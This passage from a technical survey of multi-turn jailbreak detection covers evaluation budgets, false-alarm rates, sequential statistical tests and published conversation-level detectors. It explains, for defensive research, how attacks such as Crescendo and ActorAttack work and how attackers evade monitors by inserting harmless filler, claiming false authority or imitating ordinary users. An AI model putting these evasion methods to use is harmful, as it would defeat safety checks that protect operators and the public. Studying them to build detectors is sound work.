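5. **State the budget.** The report of the test gives the number of messages, conversations and accounts, the computing cost and the hours of human work, along with the success rate at several budgets.

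The proportion of harmless conversations in step 1 affects how many of a detector's alarms are false. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) evaluates its detector on equal numbers of harmless and attacking prompts, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a test with 1,000 of each, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones. If a million real conversations include only 100 attacks, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate is 1% in both cases, but in the second, a company that banned people whenever the detector raised an alarm would be wrong 99% of the time.

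Confirming a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The sample should include people whose harmless questions resemble an attack, such as the customer with an old kettle and a worn filter.

Success needs a stricter definition than in a test without a detector. Using the earlier notation, with *D* for the detector's score, *hₛ* for the trajectory up to turn *s* (including the reply the model is about to send) and *θ* for the threshold from step 1, an attack succeeds if at some turn *t* within the budget

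J(Oₜ, T) ≥ τ and D(hₛ) < θ for every s ≤ t.

An attack should count as a success only if the target gives the harmful answer before the detector raises an alarm. An alarm one turn later is too late to withhold the answer but may still get the account banned, so testers should record it separately. People should also check a sample of the successes.

Evaluators should also run the same attacker, on the same budget, against the target without the detector. With PIGuard defending GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 49%, down from 75% without any defence. If the undefended rate had been 50%, the same 49% would have shown that PIGuard had almost no effect.

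A goal should count as achieved if any attempt within the budget succeeds, as with GOAT's ASR@10. OpenAI uses a version of this rule for GPT-6 Astra, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. The curve of success against budget also indicates whether the testers stopped too early. Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a larger budget would probably have added little unless they had started several searches in parallel. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the final rate is only a lower limit.

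The shop could then report, for example, that testers who knew its detector's design identified the spring kettle in 12% of runs. The report would also state that each run used up to 50 fresh chats and one day's work, and that the detector's threshold flags one ordinary customer in 1,000. If the shop changes the detector in response, it has to run the search again, because the 12% was measured on the old version and the next attacker will know about the new one.

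## What would it mean for a detector to track intent?

Researchers use the phrase "tracking intent" for three different calculations. A detector can estimate the user's purpose from their messages, measure how far the conversation has moved from where it started, or add up what the model's answers have already revealed. Each needs different evidence, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

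### Purpose, drift and disclosure

To estimate a user's purpose, a detector needs information about how people with harmful and harmless purposes write, and how common each group is. The user's messages are the main evidence, although an account's history or a verified job could also help.

Measuring drift takes only a starting point and a way to calculate distance. The software in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* turns the user's opening aim into a list of numbers and does the same with a summary of the conversation after each turn. Its drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which gives 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite ones. The software also checks whether the model has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

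Disclosure depends on the model's answers, so the same framework records which sensitive facts they have revealed about each person or thing. It squares the share revealed so that the last few facts count for more than the first few. If the kitchen shop listed four secret facts about its spring kettle, revealing one would give 1/16 and revealing three would give 9/16, before any weighting for sensitivity. But the chatbot's most useful clue was a filter that fits nothing on sale, given in an answer that didn't mention the kettle. A detector would have to work out what a customer could infer from that answer.

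Four invented conversations show how the three measures can disagree.

| Conversation | Purpose | Drift | What the answers give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist starts with village life and ends up asking about poisons | Harmless | Large | Little, if the answers are only as detailed as the story needs |
| An expert asks three narrow questions in their own field | Harmful | Almost none | The one detail they lacked |
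| A rival works out the spring kettle | Harmful | Small | The whole secret |
| A customer with a worn filter asks the rival's first four questions | Harmless | Small | Most of the secret |

A drift detector would flag the novelist and miss the expert. A disclosure detector would treat the customer almost the same as the rival. That may suit the shop, which wants to keep the kettle secret from both.

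Training data can mix these meanings. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user attempted one, and others only if the model produced the forbidden content. An attack that the model refused throughout is labelled a jailbreak only in the first kind of dataset.

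*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such signals diverge by giving each question its own check, or gate. One language model runs all four gates, and any gate can block the conversation. Before the target replies, the intent gate assesses what a full answer would let someone do, the context gate looks for claimed roles or permissions, and the consistency gate looks for escalation or a harmful task split into pieces. The output gate checks the answer before the user sees it. Despite its name, the intent gate judges the requested content regardless of why the user wants it.

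The table shows which gate blocked each conversation first.

| Attacks | Conversations | Intent | Context | Consistency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 100 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Crescendo | 50 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 2 |
| ActorAttack | 50 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| Written by people | 50 | 2 | 2 | 27 | 12 |

ActorAttack's questions often looked harmless until the answer combined the pieces, so the output gate accounted for more than half of the blocks there. Each block is counted only for the first gate to fire, so the counts understate how much the gates overlap. With the intent gate switched off, the other gates still blocked 86 of the 100 direct requests.

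The Crescendo results show that a harmful purpose often does not lead to a harmful answer. The gates blocked all 50 conversations, but the same target without any defence gave a harmful answer in only 10% of them. All 50 blocks were correct if the aim is to stop people with harmful purposes, but about 45 were unnecessary if the aim is to stop harmful answers.

Combining the signals doesn't automatically help. *Stateful Guardrails* takes a weighted sum of its three signals, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.52 on one set of artificial conversations, barely better than guessing. A search for better weights raised it to 0.78, with no weight on topic drift. Some of the attacks in that set stay on topic by design, or surround the harmful question with long distractions. The disclosure score was also unreliable, because harmless conversations about Marie Curie or Alan Turing could name more people and places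 than the attacks did.

### Purpose as a running estimate

Of the three, only purpose is intent in the strict sense. Probability theory gives an exact rule for estimating it. The detector starts with the odds that a new conversation has a harmful purpose. After each message, it multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier that message is from a harmful user than from a harmless one, given the conversation so far:

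Lₜ = P(mₜ | hₜ₋₁, harmful) / P(mₜ | hₜ₋₁, harmless)

odds after n turns = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Here *mₜ* is the message at turn *t* and *hₜ₋₁* is the trajectory before it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 has a harmful purpose, and a harmful user is three times as likely as a harmless one to send each message in such a conversation.

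| Messages | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 18% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 66% |

No single message here is good evidence of a harmful purpose. After the first message, the chance that the user is harmless is still 99.97%, but after nine, a harmful purpose is more likely than not.

The words "given the conversation so far" prevent double counting. A user whose connection keeps failing might send the same question nine times. If the detector multiplied the odds by three each time, it would reach 66% from the evidence of a single question. Once the first copy is in the history, a harmless user with a bad connection is about as likely to send another as an attacker is, so the later ratios should be close to 1.

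Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios, so a developer has to estimate them from examples, for instance by training a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations. If the classifier is well calibrated on that mix and reports a 90% chance of an attack, the odds are 9 to 1, so the whole conversation has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 1 in 10,000 real conversations is an attack, the actual probability is about 0.09%. The estimate also depends on where the examples came from. If programs wrote the attacks and people wrote the harmless conversations, the ratio will partly measure the difference between programs' writing and people's.

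### When is there enough evidence?

Running odds don't by themselves determine when to act. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a rule for this, the sequential probability ratio test, which found early use in factory quality control. An inspector who pays for every item tested wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test adds up the logarithms of the ratios,

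λₙ = log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ,

and compares the total with two limits:

- If λₙ ≥ log((1 − β) / α), decide that the purpose is harmful.
- If λₙ ≤ log(β / (1 − α)), decide that it is harmless.
- Otherwise, wait for another message.

The developer chooses *α*, the tolerated false-alarm rate, and *β*, the tolerated share of attacks missed, and the limits approximately meet both rates. With *α* at 0.1% and *β* at 10%, an alarm requires a combined ratio of 900. At a ratio of 3 per message, this takes seven messages. By then the probability of a harmful purpose is only 18%, as the table shows. The test limits how often each kind of user gets the wrong verdict, but doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct.

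*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews how good this test is. If the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution, no other test with the same error limits needs fewer of them on average. But messages in a conversation depend on one another. For dependent data, Tze Leung Lai proved a weaker result in 1981: the test is nearly the fastest possible as the error rates approach zero, provided that the average evidence per observation settles quickly enough towards a constant. That average has little time to settle in a five-turn attack, so the theorem offers limited reassurance about a chat detector.

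The lower limit creates a further problem in a conversation. If the test declares a user harmless after three messages and stops, the user can begin the attack with the fourth. Someone's purpose can also genuinely change midway. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, handles both cases. It replaces the lower limit with a floor at zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log Lₜ)

and raises an alarm when *Wₜ* reaches a threshold *b*. Harmless messages can't build up credit for later. Suppose a user sends three messages with a ratio of 1/3 each and then five with a ratio of 3. An ordinary running total ends at a combined ratio of 9, but CUSUM ends at 243 because it ignores the harmless opening.

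An attacker can still defeat the detector by putting harmless filler between the real questions. If a message with a ratio of 1/3 follows each one with a ratio of 3, the total returns to zero every time. Developers can counter this by including padded attacks in the training examples. Filler will then be common in attacks too, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with noisy data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations. Half the threshold would have allowed much faster detection but caused a false alarm before the shift. Average delay may also be the wrong thing to minimise, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues for changes that a monitor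 must catch within a fixed period. In a conversation, that period ends with the harmful answer, so the important figure is the probability of an alarm before that answer.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations. It converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to the running total. When the total nears the threshold, the system runs an additional check. Page's method uses true likelihood ratios, so harmless messages lower the total on average. Because *SafeDream* uses the harmless average as its baseline, harmless messages raise the total roughly as often as they lower it, and the floor at zero removes some of the decreases. The total can therefore creep up during a long harmless chat, although a higher baseline would prevent this.

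A detector's settings may not carry over between models either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 changing dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The researchers scheduled the changes themselves and were not studying attacks. Still, a company that changes its chatbot's model should probably set its detector's threshold again.

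### Why averaging turn scores fails

A detector that averages the risk scores of individual turns can't distinguish a conversation with one alarming message from one with ten mildly unusual ones. For example, nine turns scored 0.1 and one scored 0.9 average 0.18, and so do ten turns scored 0.18.

Likelihood ratios can account for both a single alarming message and a series of mildly unusual ones. Suppose a score of 0.1 is equally common among harmful and harmless users, 0.18 is three times as common among harmful ones, and 0.9 is 1,000 times as common. One message scoring 0.9 then multiplies the odds that the user is harmful by 1,000, while ten messages scoring 0.18 multiply them by about 59,000. Adding up raw scores, as with the shop's five messages, makes a harmless conversation look worse with every extra turn. Adding the logarithms of the ratios avoids this because ordinary messages contribute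 zero or less.

Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that persistence can't raise a conversation's average score. If every turn scores *s*, any weighted average of the turns is also *s*, whether there are two turns or 20. He tested this on nine short attacks he had written by hand, with a blocking threshold of 0.7. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, even though every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern. Guida and colleagues cite his analysis as a reason to let any one gate block a conversation instead of averaging the gates' verdicts.

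Corll's replacement is designed for software that must decide without calling a language model. It searches each message for suspicious phrases and calculates

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match + bonuses,

with bonuses for several kinds of suspicious phrase, steadily rising scores and repeated requests. Four messages at 0.5 now score 0.95 instead of 0.5, so the system blocks the conversation.

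The formula still contains an average, because it uses the *share* of matching turns. Apart from the bonuses, 20 matching turns out of 20 score the same as two out of two. Harmless turns also lower the score. Three messages at 0.3 would score 0.75 alone, but adding one harmless message reduces the score to 0.64, which is below the threshold. Harmless opening turns contributed to 15 of the system's 54 misses in Corll's main test.

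The detector caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences in an existing collection. The detector caught none of the attacks in separate sets of Crescendo-style attacks and social engineering. The wording in those attacks is innocuous, and a better way of combining scores can't help if every turn scores zero.

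### Rare attacks make most alarms false

The detector in the earlier example, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, raised 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million conversations. A flag is 90 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless conversation, so it raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 9,999 to only 90 to 9,999. Five messages with a ratio of 3 each are stronger evidence, because together they multiply the odds by 243.

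For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test more than 33,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

A detector's alarms can be correct more often in a test than in real use if attacks are more common in the test. In Corll's main test, 81.5% of the alarms were correct, which he takes as evidence that his patterns are specific enough for production use. But attacks made up 5.5% of his test conversations. If they made up 1 in 10,000, the same detector would raise about 91 correct alarms and 12,000 false ones per million conversations, so under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

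A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the 10,089 flagged conversations, it would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes the two detectors' errors are independent, but two language models that read the same text are likely to misjudge many of the same novelists.

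Developers who compare detectors have to check whether each false-alarm rate is per turn or per conversation. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations if its errors were independent.

### How the threshold should depend on the harm and the response

In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald leaves the choice of tolerable error risks to the investigator. For a chatbot, that choice depends on what the detector does after an alarm. A question about what the user is working on costs a harmless user a few seconds, and a refusal may cost them the help they came for. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful purpose, *H* the harm if the attack succeeds, *e* the share of that harm a response prevents, and *c* its cost to a harmless user. The response is better than doing nothing if

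p × e × H > (1 − p) × c.

When several responses pass this test, the company should choose the one with the largest difference between the two sides.

The next table applies this rule to the earlier example, with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a ratio of 3 per message. The costs and effects are invented. The last three columns show the message after which each response becomes the best choice, for three levels of harm measured in the same units as the costs.

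| Response | Harm prevented | Cost to a harmless user | Harm of 100 | Harm of 10,000 | Harm of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | 20% | 1 | 6th | 2nd | Never |
| Give a narrower answer | 60% | 5 | 7th | 3rd | Never |
| Refuse | 90% | 20 | 8th | 4th | From the start |

If the harm is great enough, refusing is the best choice even before the user has sent anything suspicious, so the detector doesn't need to estimate the user's purpose. A company might therefore refuse everyone who asks for instructions for a biological weapon. For a trade secret worth only 100, the same rule allows five ordinary answers before the chatbot asks anything.

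*H* should be the harm that the next answer would add, given what earlier answers have disclosed. The detector should multiply *H* by the probability that the user's purpose is harmful. A weighted sum of the two can give a high score to a suspicious user who asks for something useless for causing harm. Drift belongs in the likelihood ratio. If novelists change the subject as often as attackers do, drift has a ratio of 1 and should have no effect.

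A factory inspector who waits for more evidence tests one more item, but a chatbot that waits for another message usually has to answer the current one first, and its answer may supply the missing piece. A detector should therefore act on weaker evidence near the closure point than at the start of the conversation.

Human review adds evidence, whereas the other responses immediately protect or inconvenience someone. It is also slow, since reading the 10,089 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take 841 hours. A company could reserve review for serious harms and for decisions such as closing an account, and withhold the model's answer until the review is finished. *Stateful Guardrails* proposes a similar range of responses, including warnings, extra steps for the user, logging for later audit, and a switch to stricter rules.

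Asking users about their purpose provides evidence only if harmful and harmless users tend to answer differently. An attacker can claim to be a nurse as easily as a real nurse can. The context gate in *Cognitive Firewall* accepts unprovable professional claims so that it doesn't turn away real professionals. It blocked 12 of 16 attacks that relied on false authority, and most of those it missed used made-up credentials.

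### An attacker who writes like everyone else

If an attacker writes each message exactly as a harmless user would at the same point in the same conversation, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that the user is an attacker are the same after 100 messages as before the first. No detector, however capable its model, can improve on those odds from the text alone, because the text contains no evidence of purpose.

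Imperfect imitation also sets a limit. Any detector divides the possible conversations into those it flags and those it doesn't. Let *d* be the largest difference, over every such division, between the chance that a harmful user produces a flagged conversation and the chance that a harmless user does. Then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d.

If *d* is 0.05, a detector that flags 1% of harmless conversations can catch at most 6% of attacks. This limit applies to every possible rule, however it combines the turns.

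Close imitation also slows detection. Xie and colleagues give a formula for the shortest achievable average delay when false alarms are rare and observations are independent:

delay ≈ log(1 / false-alarm rate) / average log-ratio per message.

If a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 messages, it takes about eight messages on average to detect an attacker whose messages have a typical ratio of 3, and about 97 if the ratio is 1.1. Most of the attacks in the studies above finish within ten turns.

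Attackers can't hide everything, because they still need the answers. If harmless users hardly ever seek a particular combination of facts, a request for it is suspicious however it is worded. This evidence depends on the content of the answers sought, so it is strong only when few harmless people want the same information. Nurses and poisoners may both ask about the safe dose of a common medicine, and polite, relevant questions from either can look identical. A company can still decide whether it would give that answer to everyone who asks in that way. For example, a shop that sells kettles may be unable to tell after four messages whether it is dealing with a rival or a customer with a worn filter, but it can withhold the catalogue entry for an unannounced kettle from both.

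## Which detectors read the whole conversation, and how well do they work?

To take earlier messages into account, some detectors keep a compact memory that they update with each message. Others reread the transcript and either decide whether the next answer would complete something harmful or write out an argument about what the user wants. Most published results show large improvements over ordinary guard models. But each group tested on its own choice of attacks and harmless conversations, and that choice can affect the score as much as the detector's design does.

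### Why a longer transcript isn't enough

The obvious approach is to give an existing guard model the whole transcript every time a message arrives. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, compared this with giving the same models only the last five turns. They scored each model with F1, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct):

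F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with more text. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signs of an attack. In September 2026, Sheta and colleagues gave the same explanation for why GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, did worse when it read several messages at a time.

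Rereading also wastes compute. In a conversation with 20 messages of equal length, a detector that rereads everything after each new message processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages in total, while one that stores its results from earlier messages processes 20.

### A memory that changes with each message

DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built, keeps such a memory. They work for Highflame, which sells AI security tools. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, *eₜ*. A recurrent network, a type of model that processes a sequence one step at a time, then combines *eₜ* with its memory of the conversation so far, *hₜ₋₁*:

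hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × h̃ₜ

Here *h̃ₜ* is a proposed new memory, and *zₜ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old one it replaces. The network calculates a separate *z* for each number in the memory. If *z* were 0.1 for five messages in a row, 59% (0.9⁵) of the original value would remain. Training should make *z* small for irrelevant messages, so that small talk doesn't erase an earlier clue.

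A final classifier takes the memory and the latest message and outputs the probability of an attack. Its input includes the message because an openly harmful request should raise an alarm even at the start of a conversation. The encoder processes only the user's messages, so in the kitchen shop example DeepContext would receive what the customer asks about filters but not the chatbot's reply that one filter fits nothing the shop sells.

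The training set contained 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and much of it is proprietary. The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext's F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the two best open guard models, Granite Guardian and Llama Prompt Guard 2. F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test set, so the detection and false-alarm rates are more useful. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

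| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | about 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | about 3.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | about 5.0% |

At a similar false-alarm rate, DeepContext caught far more attacks than Granite Guardian. It took an average of 4.24 turns to detect the attacks it caught. Nobody had labelled the turn at which each attack became dangerous, so the average doesn't show how many alarms came in time. DeepContext adds 19 milliseconds per turn. The paper lists Granite Guardian's delay as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another, so the size of DeepContext's speed advantage is unclear.

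The attacks and harmless conversations in the test set also differ in ways unrelated to intent. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four. They came from different collections, and a third of the attacks came from collections that also supplied training data, though Albrethsen and colleagues didn't use any individual conversation for both training and testing. Length could explain part of DeepContext's multi-turn result, but DeepContext can't be relying on length alone, because it also scored 0.98 on a benchmark of single messages, some harmful and some harmless.

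### How counting turns can pass for detection

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, showed how powerful this shortcut can be. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and asked whether the shape of a conversation reveals how it will end. Their software turns every message and answer into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that a conversation becomes a path from *v₁* to *v_N*. It then measures the path, for example:

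- length: L = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖
- net movement: D = ‖v_N − v₁‖
- directness: D / L

Other measurements track how long the conversation keeps moving in one direction and when it jumps suddenly. A simple classifier using all of these measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones with a near-perfect ROC-AUC of 0.99.

Nearly all of that came from the number of turns. The attack program stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count from the classifier's inputs made almost no difference, because the path length still reflected the number of turns. A three-turn conversation has five steps between its six messages, while an eight-turn conversation has 15 steps, so failed attacks have longer paths regardless of their content.

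This information would be useless to a detector monitoring a live conversation, because at the third turn an attack about to succeed has lasted as long as one that will fail at the eighth.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns, and cut each to its first six. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and how they converted the text to numbers. Some signal remained even with only the first two turns, when the ROC-AUC was 0.61. Given the first four turns, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

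Even this corrected result covers an unusual group of attacks. About 5,240 of the original attacks succeeded, but only about 640 of those lasted six turns, so the equal-length test leaves out nearly nine in ten successes, including all the fastest. A ROC-AUC of 0.61 means that the early path gives some information about whether a Crescendo attack will work. But the test contains no harmless conversations, so a shop can't use it to estimate how often the software would flag an ordinary customer.

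### Harmless twins

Conversation length alone can also be enough to classify examples in published datasets. In the version of CoSafe that *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* examined, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so a detector that only counts user messages separates the two groups perfectly (ROC-AUC of 1.0).

The same paper introduced a benchmark, CRA-Bench, to remove this shortcut. Every conversation has eight turns, and the attacks have harmless "twins" on the same topics. In a twin for the kettle attack, a customer might ask about models, filters and sizes because their filter has worn out, and then ask for help with a product review. Neither the number of turns nor the word "filter" would separate the two, so a detector has to consider the questions together. Twins can still differ by accident, as with the harmless conversations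 about Marie Curie and Alan Turing that distorted the disclosure score.

The first version of the dataset has 1,200 conversations made from templates. For the second, a language model paraphrased the wording to produce 139 templates. Conversations in the training and test sets can still share a template, so a detector may do well by recognising templates it saw in training. The paper partly tests for this by leaving out one family of attacks at a time during training.

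The benchmark was also easy. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o-mini had not been trained on it, yet all three had a ROC-AUC close to 1.0 when they read whole transcripts. A perfect score on it therefore doesn't show that a specialised detector can find attacks that general-purpose models miss.

A harder test used 750 human-written attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection. All had three user messages. The paper's detector, CRA-Net, was trained only on the synthetic conversations. Its training penalised it for encoding which family an attack belonged to, to discourage it from memorising each family's style.

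| Detector | ROC-AUC on attacks written by people |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.695 |

CRA-Net's score is good evidence that some of what a detector learns from templates can carry over to human writing. But a small ready-made model did better, and a detector might still pick up differences in style between CoSafe and ShareGPT. A conversation of three messages also leaves little room for gradual escalation. Neither test covers people who leave the subject for 20 turns or return to it the next day.

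### Deciding when an answer completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, created a dataset that records when each attack becomes dangerous. An attack program explored a tree of questions, and after each answer an automated evaluator decided whether the conversation now contained enough information to achieve the harmful goal. If *g* is the goal and *xₜ* is the conversation including the answer the target is about to send, the closure point is

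t* = min { t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 },

where *Suff* is 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. For harmless conversations, *t** is infinite. Two users can ask identical questions and reach different closure points, or none, if the target gives one of them vaguer answers.

The dataset, MTID, has 8,000 attacks on 400 goals in chemistry and computer security. It also has 8,000 harmless conversations on 400 related subjects. The same program generated both, so a detector can't succeed by telling software from people. Shen and colleagues kept all the conversations from one starting request in the same part of the data, so that no goal appears in both training and test. The accuracy of the labels depends on the evaluator, however, which may rate an answer as sufficient when it wouldn't be enough for a real person.

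They used MTID to train TurnGate, a detector built on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. At every turn TurnGate reads the dialogue and the target's proposed answer, then either passes the answer or blocks it. It first learned from labelled examples and then from reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Pass the answer | Block the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure point | Reward | Penalty |
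| At the closure point | Penalty | Reward |
| In a harmless conversation | Reward | Penalty |

The penalty for blocking an attack early can shrink as the closure point approaches. TurnGate checks each answer before the user receives it, so it can still block the one that would complete the attack. In the shop example, it could let the chatbot discuss filters but block the catalogue entry.

| Detector | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the closure point | Attacks missed |
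|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| The same model, trained with one label per conversation | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

GPT-5.2 received the same dialogue and proposed answer as TurnGate and blocked about as many harmless conversations, but it missed more than four times as many attacks. Having the right information was therefore not enough to detect attacks as well as TurnGate did. Part of the gap is probably explained by TurnGate's training on attacks from the same program that produced the test attacks.

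The detector trained with one label for each whole conversation missed the fewest attacks, but only because it blocked too much. When every message in an attack is labelled "attack", a detector learns to treat innocent opening questions as dangerous. TurnGate was more precise but still blocked one in six harmless conversations. The harmless conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate should be lower among ordinary customers, but the test didn't measure how much lower.

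TurnGate also did much worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of computer-security attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on computer security. On chemistry, the version trained on computer security missed 41.2% of attacks and blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the version trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate, which seems to understate it, although TurnGate still did better overall than the ready-made monitors they compared it with.

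The choice of threshold can make one training method look better than another. TurnGate's reinforcement learning credits each decision with the rewards from all later turns. Wei and colleagues limited this to the next *K* turns,

Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊K,

and found that larger values of *K* generally gave better results at TurnGate's original blocking threshold of 0.5. When they chose a suitable threshold for each version on separate conversations, the advantage almost disappeared, and even *K* = 0 worked nearly as well as the full sum. The longer windows had mostly moved the scores relative to 0.5. A comparison of two detectors at one fixed threshold can therefore mistake a badly placed cut-off for a weaker detector.

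### Writing out the reasoning

Another approach is to have a language model explain what the conversation seems to be for before the target model responds. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced STREAM, a moderator that sits between the user and the target. STREAM reads the dialogue and writes out its reasoning. If it finds a danger, it adds a warning to the user's latest message and leaves the response to the target.

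To train the detector, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, people labelled every turn of 2,177 dialogues from known attacks. They recorded whether the turn showed an intent to attack, which of 37 kinds of harm it involved and how severe it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label, and the detector was trained on the labels and explanations. The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, information a detector never has, so they may have seen intent in questions that a harmless user could also ask.

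| Attack on GPT-4.1 | No moderator | Same small model, untrained | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 82% | 18% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 58% | 14% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 98% | 90% |

The training clearly helped against two of the attacks, but X-Teaming still nearly always succeeded. The average success rate fell from 83.3% to 40.7%, which is the headline 51.2% reduction in relative terms. With o4-mini as the target, it fell only from 84.7% to 58.0%. The same moderator may protect one model much better than another because the target can ignore a warning.

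STREAM's false alarm rate is harder to judge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM in place. Unneeded warnings could have caused that drop, but MMLU accuracy doesn't measure how often STREAM would interrupt a harmless conversation.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, put the reasoning inside the model that answers the user. Their detector shares only its name with the TRACE that assigns credit when training an attacker. Before each reply, the model fills in four fields:

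1. It lists signs of manipulation, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into pieces.
2. It writes a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the conversation, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers within limits at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

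When the shop's customer asks about filters, the model might score the worn-filter explanation 8 and the rival explanation 3, and answer. When the customer asks for the catalogue entry, it might reverse those scores and refuse. Miah and colleagues wanted to stop the model from settling on one interpretation and then looking for reasons to support it. However, the scores are the model's own judgements and aren't based on data about how often each kind of customer asks such questions.

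The training data consisted of 4,000 attacks from five programs, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the fields for each turn. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to imitate these entries and then improved through reinforcement learning, which penalised underestimating the risk by one point more heavily than overestimating it by one.

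| Defence for Llama 3.1 8B | Average attack success, seven programs | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR (reasons about safety before answering) | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

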